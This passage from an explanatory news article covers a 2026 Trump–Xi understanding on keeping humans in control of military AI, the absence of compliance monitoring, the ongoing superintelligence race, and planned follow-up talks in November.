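It is unclear how much the two leaders agreed on. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions the understanding. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation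 as a whole. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The understanding also places no limits on the race to AGI. A country could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still build a superintelligence as fast as possible. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States was ahead in the "SI race" and must stay ahead. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, quotes Trump announcing "joint guardrails" with China and adding that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump also said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would oppose any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

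McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. Still, rivals that could not manage even an incident channel would have little hope of agreeing to inspections. Small agreements let officials learn whether the other side keeps its word while giving up much less than a pause in AI development would require.

The exchange due by November was a round of talks separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The two governments scheduled it for 27 November, according to United Daily News. At the time of writing, no report had surfaced of the talks taking place or of their results. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.
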